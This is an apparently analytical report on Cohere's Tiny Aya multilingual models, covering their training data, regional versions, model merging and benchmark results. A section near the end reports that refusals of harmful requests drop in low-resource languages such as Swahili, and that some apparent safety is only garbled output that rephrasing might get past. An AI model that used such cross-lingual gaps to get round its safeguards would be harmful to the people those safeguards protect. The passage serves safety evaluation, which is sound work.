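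The team translated English prompts from real users, about 10,000 into each of 12 European languages. A larger model, Gemma 3 27B, then made the wording more natural. From that version it produced two more, one adapted to the local culture and one with harder tasks. It also wrote the answers. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model on each version and compared the results.

| Prompts used in training | Knowledge test (Global-MMLU) | School mathematics | Win rate in chat against plain translation |
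|---|---|---|---|
| Plain translation | 52.5% | 56.2% | not applicable |
| More natural wording | 53.1% | 56.5% | 57.7% |
| Cultural adaptation | 57.9% | 66.0% | 65.7% |
| Harder tasks | 54.5% | 65.1% | 61.8% |
| Half cultural, half harder | 57.2% | 67.3% | 67.7% |

New content greatly improved results on the knowledge and mathematics tests, but better wording made little difference, so even a perfect translator would leave much of the problem unsolved. Longer answers may account for some of the gains from harder tasks, because the answers to these prompts were on average 2.2 times as long and gave the model about twice as much text to learn from. Length doesn't explain the gains from cultural adaptation, where the answers were slightly shorter than with plain translation.

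### Which methods went into Tiny Aya

Cohere's researchers tested the data methods on other models, and those earlier tests are separate from what they describe for Tiny Aya itself.

| Method | Where its use is documented |
|---|---|
| Sliding-window and global attention | Tiny Aya's model card |
| Supervised fine-tuning and preference training | Tiny Aya's model card |
| Post-training that takes account of regions | Abstract of the Tiny Aya report |
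| Translated instructions and region-specific data from Mora and colleagues | Later reasoning model built on Tiny Aya |
| Fusing several teachers' answers | Earlier work on models with 7 and 111 billion parameters |
| Choosing the best teacher for each prompt | Earlier work on a model with 8 billion parameters |

The reasoning model is the best-documented case. Its ordinary instruction data contained about 4.9 million examples in all 67 languages. Mofakhami and colleagues combined translated instructions, public translation data, the Aya collection, the data from Mora and colleagues, and only the prompts from Khairi's 2025 work. Their use of these prompts doesn't establish that they also fused the answers.

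Khairi, Mora and D'souza all co-wrote the Tiny Aya report. The February models very likely use some of their methods, but shared authorship doesn't show which ones or how much they helped. Their published results come from larger models and, in Mora's case, only from European languages, so the same gains may not carry over to a 3.35-billion-parameter model in Hausa or Khmer.

### What filtering can and cannot remove

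Training on translations has two main risks. The translator can make mistakes, which the model learns as if they were correct. And a correct translation can still carry over assumptions from the original, as with Thanksgiving.

Filters help mainly with the mistakes. Mora and colleagues used a language-identification program to discard text in the wrong language. Before translation, Mofakhami and colleagues removed English reasoning examples that mixed languages, discussed translation or named a target language, since these easily turn into nonsense when translated. They also removed prompts that asked for an exact number of words or for particular capitalization. A request to write in capital letters makes no sense in Amharic or Thai, whose scripts have none.

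These rules are sensible, but they catch only problems a program can easily recognize. A fluent Swahili question about planning a Thanksgiving dinner would pass all of them. Cultural adaptation is meant to fix such prompts, but its success depends on how well the rewriting model has learned the culture. Low-resource languages are again at a disadvantage, because the translator and the teacher both tend to be weakest in them. Mora and colleagues left out very low-resource languages that existing models don't support, because they considered it obvious that the method would fail without a usable translator and teacher.

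Testing can also miss the damage. Outside English, both of Mora and colleagues' tests of open-ended writing used translated prompts, which may favour models trained on translations. The researchers also note that an automated judge may have learned from translated text and so score it higher. People who compared some of the answers also preferred the new method, but this check was feasible in only two languages, both with plenty of data.

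The lab's researchers acknowledge these weaknesses. Mofakhami and colleagues write that translated examples tie the model's cultural framing and its way of breaking down problems to English. In World Summit AI's *Multilingual AI's longitude problem*, Marzieh Fadaee, who is listed last on the Tiny Aya report, warns against uncritically relying on synthetic data and adds that a recipe from six months ago "might not work right now".

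Mora and colleagues recommend that native speakers inspect samples of the data. Doing this for 67 languages would take a lot of organizing, though the lab has already worked with volunteers in 119 countries. Checking a few hundred prompts in each language might be enough to show whether they resemble anything its speakers would ask.

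## Regional versions against one version for all languages

Cohere released four chat models rather than one: Global, which aims for the best balance across languages, and Earth, Fire and Water, each tuned for part of the world. Regional specialization here means taking a model already trained on many languages and weighting its post-training towards those of one region, while keeping its ability in the others.

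Cohere lists the same 70 languages for each of Tiny Aya's regional versions as for Global. They all share one base model, so any advantage a regional version has over Global has to come from post-training. Some other models specialize by covering fewer languages. Aya 23 did this to save capacity, and Airavata goes much further, since it is built only for Hindi.

### Which languages each version is for

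Cohere's documentation names regions, not the languages in them. Sorting the 67 named languages by geography, with English and Maltese under Europe, gives roughly this division:

| Version | Regions | Languages | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | Africa and West Asia | 14 | Amharic, Arabic, Persian, Swahili, Turkish, Yoruba |
| Fire | South Asia | 9 | Bengali, Hindi, Nepali, Tamil, Urdu |
| Water | Europe and Asia-Pacific | 44 | French, Irish, Japanese, Khmer, Polish |

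Water covers about two-thirds of the list, so it is hardly a specialist at all.

The Cohere Labs model card lists Earth as the version for West Asia, but TechCrunch's launch story, which the site Briefly reposted, listed Water. Anyone who followed the story would download the wrong version for Arabic, Hebrew, Persian or Turkish.

### Cohere's argument for regional versions

In its launch post, which BetaKit quotes, Cohere wrote that the regional approach gives each model "stronger linguistic grounding and cultural nuance" and makes it feel more natural to the people it is meant for. For that to be true, four things probably have to hold:

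- A region's languages help one another in training more than other languages do.
- Languages from distant regions get in each other's way.
- A model tuned for a region writes better in its languages and knows more about its cultures.
- The tuning does little harm to the model's other languages.

### Whether neighbours help and strangers interfere

*ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of which languages help each other in training. It scored 1,444 pairings of 38 languages, using models with 2 billion parameters, each trained on two languages in equal parts. The team measured how much text each model needed to predict one of its languages as well as a model trained on 42 billion tokens of that language alone.

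If the two-language model needs 84 billion tokens, half of them in the language being tested, the other language has made no difference and the score is zero. The score is 0.5 if the model needs 63 billion tokens and −0.5 if it needs 105 billion. The researchers measured 80 pairs this way and estimated the rest from other training results.

Language pairs that share a script averaged −0.23, compared with −0.39 for pairs that don't. Belonging to the same language family also helped, though less. Closely related pairs such as Indonesian and Malay, or Swedish and Norwegian, did well. Both averages are negative, so adding a second language usually made the model worse, even when the two languages shared a script.

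These results support grouping languages by script and family, but Cohere grouped them by region. Fire's nine languages normally use seven scripts, and only Hindi, Marathi and Nepali share one. Tamil and Telugu belong to a different family from the other seven. Urdu showed marked negative transfer with every other language in the study. English, which is from outside the region, was among the five best partners for 19 of the 30 languages in the team's main comparison, more than any other language.

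Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, tested more directly whether related languages help. They trained 1.1-billion-parameter models on a group of mostly Slavic languages, plus a large amount of English, Russian or both. English and Russian helped about equally as long as the large language made up no more than half of the text. Russian was slightly better at 60% or more, when the smaller languages had little text of their own. English and Russian together gave the best results. So a close relative helps most when a language has very little text. That is a reason to expect regional grouping to help Wolof or Lao more than Polish if they have a large relative, though Wolof has none on Cohere's list.

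The evidence that distant languages interfere with one another is weaker than the phrase "curse of multilinguality" suggests. Longpre and colleagues estimate that a developer can serve four times as many languages without reducing performance by making the model 1.4 times as large and using 2.74 times as much text in total. That is about a third less text for each language, because what a model learns from one language partly carries over to others. Foroutan and colleagues trained 3-billion-parameter models, close to Tiny Aya's size, on 25 to 400 languages. With languages in their natural proportions, the loss in English was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 languages. When they gave small languages a larger share, it rose only from 2.675 to 2.707. However, English made up 40% of the text in every run, so these figures don't measure the effect on languages with far less text.

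Both studies are also about pretraining, and all the Tiny Aya versions share the same pretrained base model. If training on Polish made that model worse at Yoruba, Earth started with the same weakness. Regional versions could avoid interference only in post-training, where the studies of Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Tiny Aya described earlier found little of it.

### Whether regional tuning adds cultural knowledge

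Cohere's case for regional versions may rest more on local content than on grammar. Work by Mora and colleagues supports this, since adapting prompts to local culture improved their model far more than better wording did. But they trained one model on 12 languages at once, and developers can also put local content into a model for all languages.

Models built for one country or region have a mixed record. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) compares three of them with four general models that companies host on their own servers. It asks the models survey questions about values and checks whether their answers shift in the right direction when the prompt gives details about the user, such as their country. The regional models did not consistently do better in their own regions. Jais, an Arabic model with 8 billion parameters, did worse than all four general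 models on Egypt, Jordan and Morocco whenever the prompt included such details. These results show that building a model for a region does not guarantee better performance there, but they are not a fair test of regional tuning, because the regional and general models differ in much more than their region.

A fairer comparison is between a regional model and the general model it came from. *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026) did this for language tutoring and found that models with extra training on African languages did worse than their originals. The paper suggests this was because the extra training, which included code, mathematics and synthetic text, did not match the task of teaching English-speaking learners. The paper also tested Tiny Aya Global, which did worse than the smaller Gemma 2 2B, but its list of models does not include Earth, the version Cohere recommends for African languages.

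Speaking a language and knowing its culture may be separate skills. One team in Cohere's mentoring programme varied the language, place and context of questions so that they pointed to different cultures. Models often relied on shallow cues, and their behaviour shifted unexpectedly. A regional version could pick up such cues from its training without learning much about the region.

### What happens to the other languages

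Many people need languages from more than one region. A Moroccan may use both Arabic, which falls under Earth, and French, which falls under Water. If regional tuning made each version much worse at languages outside its region, that person would have to keep both versions or use Global.

Training a model narrowly on one language can make it worse at others. Gain, Singh and Ekbal (2026), in *One Model to Translate Them All?*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to translate from English into Hindi. They scored translations with chrF, which measures, from 0 to 100, how closely the characters match those of a reference translation. The model reached 54.5 in Hindi, but its Bengali score fell from 23.5 to 0.6, presumably because it now answered in Hindi whatever language was requested.

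A regional version that keeps training on some examples in every language should lose far less. For this reason, Mofakhami and colleagues trained their reasoning model partly on ordinary instructions in all 67 languages. Still, a list of 70 supported languages doesn't show how much worse Earth's French is than Global's. No outside group seems to have published a comparison of Earth, Fire or Water with Global, so users have to trust Cohere's descriptions or run their own tests.

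### Merging specialists into one model

Model merging might offer both specialization and breadth. Developers train separate specialists from the same starting point, then combine their parameters into one model of the original size. Cohere used merging for Aya Expanse. The simplest version is a weighted average, which Valero, Ribalta i Albado and colleagues (2026), in *Merge and Conquer*, write as:

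θ_merged = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + … + wₙθₙ

Each θ is the full set of parameters of one model, and each w is the weight that developers give it. The weights add up to one. Suppose a developer merges a Hindi and a Zulu specialist with weights of 0.5 each. For two of the billions of parameters, the result might be:

| | Base model | Hindi specialist | Zulu specialist | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter A | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
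| Parameter B | 0.10 | 0.40 | −0.20 | 0.10 |

Both specialists raised parameter A, so it is also higher in the merged model. They moved parameter B in opposite directions, so averaging returns it to its starting value and erases what each specialist had stored there. More elaborate methods reduce this problem by discarding the smallest changes and averaging only the remaining ones that agree in direction.

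Valero and colleagues had good results merging models for Basque, Catalan, Galician and Spanish. They trained base models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on about 3.5 billion tokens of one language each, then merged them with instruction-following versions of the same models. The merged models followed instructions in the new language, and the team could combine several languages in one model. When a better instruction-following version of the same base model comes out, developers can merge again without repeating the language training.

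Merging also makes updates cheaper. In *Improving Training Efficiency and Reducing Maintenance Costs via Language Specific Model Merging* (2026), Dmonte, Gupta and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model separately on English, German, French, Japanese and Chinese, then merged the results. Updating one language cost $31.50, compared with $119.70 for joint training. The best merged models matched a jointly trained one in summarization (0.836 against 0.835) and commonsense reasoning (0.800 against 0.795), but were worse at judging whether a text is positive or negative (0.724 against 0.750). Results were similar with a 3-billion-parameter model, though the merged version fell slightly further behind on sentiment.

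These five languages all have plenty of text, and two of the three tasks require little or no writing. Translation is harder. Gain and colleagues trained eight specialists, one for each direction between English and Hindi, Bengali, Tamil or Telugu. They then merged the four that translate into English and, separately, the four that translate from it. The table gives average chrF scores for the four languages.

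| Model | Into English | From English |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen model | 32.1 | 22.9 |
| Specialists, each in its own language | 58.5 | 51.6 |
| One model trained on all four languages | 41.6 | 39.3 |
| Best merged model | 48.5 | 23.7 |

Merging worked fairly well when all the specialists wrote English. When each wrote a different language, the best merged model was barely better than the original, and the other three methods produced worse models than the original. The team found that the specialists still used mostly the same parts of the network but had changed its upper layers, which prepare the output, in incompatible ways. A regional chat model has to write in its region's languages, so the results from specialists writing different languages are the better guide. All four Indian languages belong to Fire's region, so merging did poorly even with languages from a single region.

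The same table contains the best evidence for specialization. At almost Tiny Aya's size, specialists translating from English beat the joint model by about 12 points on average. But each specialist handled only one language in one direction. Fire is more like the joint model because it has to handle nine South Asian languages and keep supporting nearly 60 others.

### Cohere's own test of wider coverage

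Cohere Labs later ran an experiment much closer to the choice between regional versions and Global. Mofakhami and colleagues wanted Tiny Aya to write its reasoning trace, the intermediate text before the final answer, in the language of the question. They picked two languages from each of five regions: German and French, Japanese and Korean, Hindi and Bengali, Arabic and Persian, and Swahili and Zulu. From Tiny Aya Base they trained 16 models:

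- ten with English and one other language
- five regional models with English and both languages of one region
- one with English and all ten languages

The study used up to 5,000 translated reasoning examples per language and tested the models on school mathematics, instruction following and everyday physical knowledge. It averaged scores within each region and then across regions to keep well-covered regions from dominating.

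Accuracy stayed about the same as coverage grew, in English, in the languages with reasoning examples and in those without. So did the share of answers with in-language reasoning, as long as the model had seen reasoning examples in that language. What changed was the share in languages for which it had seen none:

| Test | One language | Two languages from a region | All ten languages |
|---|---|---|---|
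| School mathematics (MGSM) | 14% | 35% | 60% |
| Instruction following (Marco-Bench-MIF) | 10% | 13% | 16% |
| Physical knowledge (GlobalPIQA) | 19% | 21% | 42% |

Wider coverage therefore helped new languages without measurably hurting the old ones. However, some of the gain may have come from more data rather than more variety. With a limit of 5,000 examples per language, the ten-language model could be trained on ten times as many non-English reasoning examples as a one-language model. A version with 500 examples in each of ten languages would have separated the effect of variety from the effect of quantity.

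The team also tried merging five specialists from this experiment. The merged model was accurate but reasoned entirely in English. Each specialist had learned to reason in its own language, and averaging cancelled those changes, much as it did with parameter B. Continuing to train an English reasoning model on the other languages made it reason in the right language more often, but also made it less accurate, and it sometimes confused languages. Mixing all the data from the start gave the best compromise.

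Mofakhami and colleagues conclude that one jointly trained model transfers better than regional specialists, but their experiment doesn't establish whether this holds for Earth, Fire and Water. The gain was in languages without reasoning examples, whereas someone who chooses Fire for Tamil presumably does so because Cohere trained it on Tamil. The experiment's regional models had only two regional languages each, so each language had at most one neighbour to learn from. Their reasoning examples were translated from English and so had little local content. If Fire's advantage lies in knowing about Indian weddings or writing natural Marathi, the experiment would mostly not have detected it, although GlobalPIQA does use questions specific to a language and culture.

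The regional models were no more accurate than the ten-language model in languages the models had trained on, which counts against the idea that separating regions protects their languages from interference. The remaining argument for separate versions is that local content from one region might crowd out another's in a small model. To test this, Cohere could train Global on the combined data of all three regional versions and have native speakers compare the answers. For reasoning, Cohere chose a single model for all regions.

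### Which versions people download

The counts on a copy of Cohere's Hugging Face page from 27 August 2026 give a rough idea of what users prefer. The page doesn't label them, but Hugging Face normally shows downloads over the previous month. The page separately lists quantized files, which store the parameters with fewer bits so that the model needs less memory.

| Version | Standard files | Quantized files |
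|---|---|---|
| Global | 5,910 | 2,760 |
| Base | 1,520 | not listed |
| Earth | 1,480 | 137 |
| Fire | 968 | 193 |
| Water | 422 | 236 |

Global had about twice as many downloads as the three regional versions combined in the standard format, and almost five times as many in the quantized format. Among the regional versions, Earth had the most downloads in the standard format but the fewest in the quantized format, so we can't tell from these counts which region's users are most interested.

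Download counts are weak evidence even for Global's lead. One person or automated program can download a model many times, and the counts leave out Kaggle, Ollama and Cohere's paid platform. Many developers also probably try Global first, without comparing it with the others, because Cohere's sample code uses it.

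## Equal quality across languages

Cohere presents Tiny Aya Global as the version with the best balance across languages, calling it "globally balanced" in the abstract of its technical report. In the base model's card, Cohere Labs promises "strong open-ended generation quality across its full language coverage". Neither the abstract nor the card defines balance, so anyone checking the claim must first choose a measure.

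### Three ways to measure balance

Suppose a test gives a model one score for each language. There are at least three reasonable ways to turn those scores into a measure of balance:

- **Spread** is the highest language score minus the lowest. A smaller spread is better. Researchers also use the standard deviation, which depends less on a single odd language.
- **Worst-language score** is the score in the model's weakest language. Higher is better.
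- **Tier gap** is the average score in languages with a lot of text online minus the average in languages with little. Smaller is better.

A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. The scores in this table are invented.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 62 | 92 | 90 |
| Polish | 60 | 90 | 85 |
| Thai | 61 | 88 | 50 |
| Shona | 60 | 72 | 80 |
| Lao | 59 | 70 | 75 |
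| Wolof | 58 | 68 | 70 |
| Average | 60 | 80 | 75 |
| Spread | 4 | 24 | 40 |
| Worst-language score | 58 | 68 | 50 |
| Tier gap (first three against last three) | 2 | 20 | 0 |

Model A has the smallest spread, but Model B scores higher than Model A in all six languages and has the highest worst-language score of any model. Model C has no tier gap because its high scores in French and Polish offset its failure in Thai.

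A developer could reduce the spread or the tier gap just by making the model worse at French. That wouldn't raise the worst-language score, so this score is the hardest of the three to game. But it depends on a single language, so it is unreliable if the test has few questions in that language.

### A grammar test in 101 languages

In *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, Chen and Jumelet (2026) at the University of Groningen tested Tiny Aya and five other model families on MultiBLiMP, a collection of 121,305 sentence pairs in 101 languages. Each pair has a grammatical sentence and a copy with one wrong word form, such as "Many details remain to be worked out" and "Many details remains to be worked out".

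In the main test, the researchers don't ask the model a question. They measure which sentence it finds more likely:

1. The model reads the grammatical sentence and computes the probability of each token, given the tokens before it.
2. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole sentence.
3. The researchers repeat this for the ungrammatical sentence.
4. The model gets the pair right if the grammatical sentence has the higher probability.

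Guessing would score 50%. The method needs no translator and no second model as a judge, which is an advantage in languages where both are weak. But every pair tests only agreement, meaning whether a verb or participle matches its subject in number, person or gender, so a model could pass and still give wrong or clumsy answers.

Chen and Jumelet sorted the languages into four tiers by the amount of text in Common Crawl. They could only estimate how much text each model was trained on, because no developer has released its training data. The table gives average accuracy for two base models.

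| Tier | Tokens in Common Crawl | Languages | Tiny Aya Base | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super high | More than 100 billion | 7 | 97.6% | 98.6% |
| High | 1 to 100 billion | 38 | 88.0% | 96.8% |
| Mid | 10 million to 1 billion | 20 | 74.1% | 86.6% |
| Low or zero | Up to 10 million | 36 | 62.1% | 66.7% |
| All | | 101 | 76.7% | 84.2% |

In the lowest tier of languages, Tiny Aya scores only about a quarter of the way from random guessing to a perfect score. Its score drops 35.5 percentage points from the top tier to the bottom, compared with 31.9 for Gemma 3 27B. Tiny Aya's lower average is expected, since Gemma has eight times as many parameters. But Tiny Aya nearly matches Gemma in the best-resourced languages and trails it most in the middle two tiers, while Cohere's emphasis on smaller languages would suggest the opposite.

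Even the 1-billion-parameter base version of Gemma 3, a smaller model, averaged 77.3%, slightly more than Tiny Aya. Chen and Jumelet conclude that, despite claims of more equal support, Tiny Aya "remains heavily skewed towards high resource languages".

### Languages on Cohere's list and languages off it

That verdict needs qualifying, because Cohere never claimed to support most of these languages. Its list includes only 41 of the 101, counting the test's single Serbo-Croatian entry. Only five of the 56 in the bottom two tiers are listed: Amharic, Welsh, Irish, Gujarati and Wolof. The others include extinct languages such as Gothic, Hittite and Ancient Egyptian.

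The study's results for individual languages make it possible to separate the two groups. This table gives Tiny Aya Base's average accuracy in each.

| Tier | Listed languages | Accuracy | Unlisted languages | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super high | 7 | 97.6% | 0 | not applicable |
| High | 29 | 91.6% | 9 | 76.4% |
| Mid | 4 | 82.7% | 16 | 72.0% |
| Low or zero | 1 | 82.3% | 35 | 61.5% |
| All | 41 | 91.5% | 60 | 66.5% |

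Much of the apparent skew comes from languages Cohere didn't list. This is clearest in the high tier, which has a fair number of both listed and unlisted languages. Tiny Aya scores 15 points lower there in unlisted languages than in listed ones, while Gemma 3 27B scores about the same in both groups (96.1% and 97.0%). Gemma therefore leads Tiny Aya by about 20 points in the unlisted languages and about 5 in the listed ones.

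According to the instructions for a later version of Tiny Aya, the model can speak "many more languages" than the 67. In these results, the base model scored only 64.6% in Albanian, 66.1% in Armenian and 69.5% in Icelandic, which are not on the list but have plenty of text online. It did better in Macedonian, at 87.2%, probably because Macedonian is close to Bulgarian, which is on the list.

The listed languages still show a gap, from 97.6% in the top tier to 91.6% in the high tier and about 82% in the bottom two. Part of the drop from the top tier to the high tier comes from unexpectedly low scores in South Asian languages. Tiny Aya Base scored 67.0% in Hindi, 74.1% in Marathi and 61.9% in Bengali. The Bengali figure is based on only 21 pairs, but Hindi has 1,447, so chance can't explain the Hindi score. Even the smallest Qwen3.5 model, with 0.8 billion parameters, scored 90.8% in Hindi.

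Tiny Aya also scored 96.5% in Urdu, and everyday Hindi and Urdu have almost the same grammar. For a language model, the main difference between them is the script. In Hindi, agreement often depends on a small vowel sign that is attached to the last consonant but stored as a separate character. Perhaps Tiny Aya's tokenizer handles these signs in a way that distorts the comparison between the two sentences, in which case the score may greatly understate how well the model handles Hindi grammar. Otherwise, Cohere has a serious problem in one of the world's most widely spoken languages. Hindi speakers could easily settle the question by reading some of the model's answers.

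Without Hindi, Marathi and Bengali, the average for listed languages in the high tier rises from 91.6% to 94.4%. Outside South Asia, Tiny Aya also compares well with models of its own size in many of the languages Cohere chose:

| Language | Tiny Aya Base | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonian | 91.5% | 88.5% | 73.3% |
| Latvian | 93.7% | 90.8% | 83.5% |
| Finnish | 94.6% | 94.5% | 81.3% |
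| Hindi | 67.0% | 98.6% | 97.4% |

Chen and Jumelet are right that Tiny Aya is much better in some languages than in others. But among the languages Cohere lists as supported, the imbalance is considerably smaller than the tier averages suggest. The test also can't show how balanced Tiny Aya is in the languages where its claims matter most. Three of the five listed languages in the lower tiers are European or have very few pairs (Gujarati has seven), and Hausa, Yoruba, Khmer and Lao are not in the collection.

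### What post-training does to grammar

Most people will use a chat model. When Chen and Jumelet ran the same test on Global, which is a chat model, average accuracy was 74.6%, down from 76.7% for the base model. Other model families also lost accuracy, some much more.

| Model | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny Aya (3.35B) | 76.7% | 74.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 81.4% | 74.4% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 82.6% | 74.6% |
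| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.6% | 74.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 77.3% | 75.3% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 77.8% | 78.5% |

Tiny Aya scores lowest among these base models, but after post-training it is level with Gemma and Llama. Comparing only base models would therefore make it look worse than it is in practice.

The drop likely occurs because post-training rewards helpful answers, mostly in languages with plenty of examples, and does nothing specific to keep "remain" more probable than "remains". It changes parameters that all languages share, which can reverse a weak preference for the correct form. In the largest model of each family, more pairs went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. For Gemma 4 31B, the base model had only a weak preference on most of the pairs that changed to wrong, including the one about "many details".

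Some of the drop may also come from the test itself, because the researchers placed the sentences inside each post-trained model's chat format, where a bare sentence about details is unusual.

Post-training lowered Tiny Aya's accuracy by 4.4 points in the top tier, about 3 in each of the middle two and 0.3 in the lowest, where the model had little accuracy to lose. The gap between the top and bottom tiers shrank from 35.5 to 31.4 points, so by that measure the model became more balanced, even though the average fell in every tier. Listed languages fell from 91.5% to 87.9% and unlisted ones from 66.5% to 65.6%, but Wolof and Welsh each gained about 5 points.

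Chen and Jumelet also express each language's drop as a share of the base model's lead over guessing:

normalized loss = (base accuracy − post-trained accuracy) / (base accuracy − 50%)

On this measure, Tiny Aya lost 1.4% on average, the least among the largest models from each of the six families, and Gemma 4 31B lost the most, at 30.9%. Tiny Aya's low average depends heavily on Bhojpuri, an unlisted language with 34 pairs. The base model got 18 of them right and Global got 24. Because 18 is only one more than half, the formula counts this gain of six pairs as a loss of −600%. Without Bhojpuri, Tiny Aya's average loss would be about 8%. In percentage points, its drop was the third smallest of the six.

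A model that assigns a higher probability to the correct sentence may still fail to identify it when asked. When the researchers asked Global directly, in English, it chose the right sentence 54.8% of the time, barely better than chance. In the best-resourced languages, it was right only about 65% of the time. Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B did no better overall, so this weakness seems common in models of this size. None of the three is reliable enough to correct a language learner's work.

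### Reading comprehension in 46 languages

Belebele, a reading test, covers some languages that the grammar test leaves out, including Hausa and Yoruba. Each item has a short passage and a question with four possible answers, so guessing scores 25%. The passages and questions are translations of one another, so scores are easier to compare across languages than scores from separate tests. In *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) used Belebele to check three small chat models before studying how models forget facts.

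Of their 46 languages, 42 are on Cohere's list. The averages below are calculated from the scores for each language. The seven African languages on the list (Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Malagasy, Shona, Swahili and Yoruba) serve as a proxy for a low-resource tier.

| | Tiny Aya Global | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 46 languages | 60.0% | 70.1% | 45.2% |
| 42 listed languages | 62.6% | 72.6% | 46.8% |
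| Seven African languages | 49.1% | 33.6% | 28.4% |
| Other 35 listed languages | 65.3% | 80.4% | 50.5% |
| Gap between these two groups | 16.2 points | 46.8 points | 22.1 points |
| Spread across listed languages | 34.5 points | 64.0 points | 60.7 points |
| Worst listed language | 39.9% | 27.4% | 22.9% |

Tiny Aya comes first on all three measures of balance, but it scores lower than Qwen3-4B in 35 of the 42 listed languages, usually by a wide margin. In English it scores 74.4% and Qwen 91.4%; in Arabic it scores 63.0% and Qwen 85.4%. Part of Tiny Aya's balance therefore comes from being weaker in the languages where Qwen is strong, like Model A in the invented example.

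But Tiny Aya does outperform Qwen in the seven African languages, scoring 50.1% to Qwen's 28.1% in Hausa and 61.8% to 43.8% in Swahili. In several of these languages, Qwen scores close to chance, while Tiny Aya gets a useful share of the questions right. A school in northern Nigeria would do better with Tiny Aya, but one in Vietnam would do better with Qwen, which leads there by 86.0% to 67.4%. The two models are almost level in Burmese (52.9% and 53.3%). Lao and Khmer aren't in this test either, so we can't tell from it whether Tiny Aya's advantage extends to smaller Asian languages.

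Llama's scores are harder to interpret. It scored 22.9% in Portuguese, worse than guessing, even though Meta officially supports the language. It may have failed to give answers in the expected format, so the comparison with Qwen is more reliable.

On the reading test, Tiny Aya scored 57.9% in Hindi and 58.2% in Urdu, which makes it more likely that the low Hindi grammar score reflects the script or the scoring method rather than a general weakness in Hindi. In Kyrgyz, an unlisted language, the base model got 94.0% of the grammar pairs right, but Global answered only 40.8% of the reading questions correctly, so getting verb endings right is not enough to understand a passage.

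Neither test measures translation or step-by-step reasoning, and balance in those could look different.

### Whether harmful requests get the same answer in every language

A chat model should refuse to help with serious harm whatever language the user writes in, but small models often don't. According to *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026), models from several families refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9% in mid-resource ones and 43.9% in low-resource ones.

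*Lost in Refusal* (Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham, 2026) tested Tiny Aya Global on the same 291 harmful requests in four languages. A second model, Qwen3Guard, judged whether each answer was a refusal and whether it was unsafe. Qwen3Guard also checked the answers to about 250 harmless requests in each language.

| Language | Refused harmful requests | Unsafe answers to harmful requests | "Unsafe" answers to harmless requests |
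|---|---|---|---|
| English | 71.1% | 6.9% | 1.6% |
| Chinese | 66.3% | 8.6% | 4.8% |
| Korean | 59.8% | 5.2% | 5.6% |
| Swahili | 50.9% | 6.2% | 10.4% |

The refusal rate is 20 points lower in Swahili than in English, but the share of answers marked unsafe is almost the same. At least 43% of the Swahili answers were neither refusals nor marked unsafe, compared with at least 22% in English. Some of these may be sensible replies that steer the user elsewhere, while others may be too vague or garbled to help.

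The last column gives reason to distrust the Swahili figures. The checker marked a larger share of answers unsafe when the request was harmless than when it was harmful, which makes little sense if it was detecting harm. It agreed with the researchers' own labels at least 80% of the time in English, Chinese and Korean, but less than 80% of the time in Swahili. The apparently equal rates of unsafe answers are therefore weak evidence of equal safety.

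A broader study, *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026), suggests that poor language quality explains much of the problem. The researchers used Grok 3 to write harmful and harmless requests based on realistic situations in African countries, then had native speakers check them. The requests covered ten languages, eight of them on Cohere's list (Oromo and Twi are not). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored the answers from 0 to 100 for how well they handled risk and, separately, for language quality. One of the researchers works at Cohere Labs and co-wrote the Tiny Aya report, but the results are unfavorable to Tiny Aya.

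| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Gap | Language quality, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Aya Global | 49.0 | 79.6 | 30.6 | 35.2 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 46.3 | 82.2 | 35.9 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 36.0 | 78.0 | 42.0 | 16.4 |
| AfriqueQwen3.5 4B | 50.6 | 70.0 | 19.4 | 39.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 2.1 | 86.2 |

Tiny Aya has a smaller gap than the general models of similar size and writes better in African languages. AfriqueQwen, which its developers adapted to African languages, has an even smaller gap, partly because it does worse in English. All the small models are far behind GPT-5.6 Luna, a large commercial model that needs an internet connection.

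Azime and colleagues found that models often failed to help with harmful requests only because their answers were incomplete, irrelevant or badly written. They call this "incidental non-assistance". Counting all unhelpful answers as safe would be misleading, because rephrasing the request, or using a later version of the model with better Hausa, might produce the harmful answer. Improving a model's ability in African languages without improving its safety training could therefore make it more dangerous.

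*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* offers a more hopeful explanation for the missing refusals. In the models it studied, a simple measurement of internal activity could still separate harmful from harmless requests in low-resource languages, even where the models rarely refused. If the same is true of Tiny Aya, developers may only need to connect this existing internal distinction to proper refusals, without training the model to distinguish harmful requests in each language.

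An experiment with Tiny Aya Earth fits this idea. Azime and colleagues trained the model further on requests paired with suitable answers, in English and African languages. Its score for telling safe requests from unsafe ones in African languages rose from 75.5% to 86.8%, and it more often answered harmful requests with clear refusals instead of garbled text.

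## Translation quality

Cohere suggested offline translation as a use for Tiny Aya, and in the abstract of the technical report it calls the model "state-of-the-art in translation quality". That could mean better than every other system, better than other models of its size, or better on average over a chosen set of languages. Which model scores higher can depend on the languages chosen, as it did for Tiny Aya and Qwen3-4B on the Belebele reading test.

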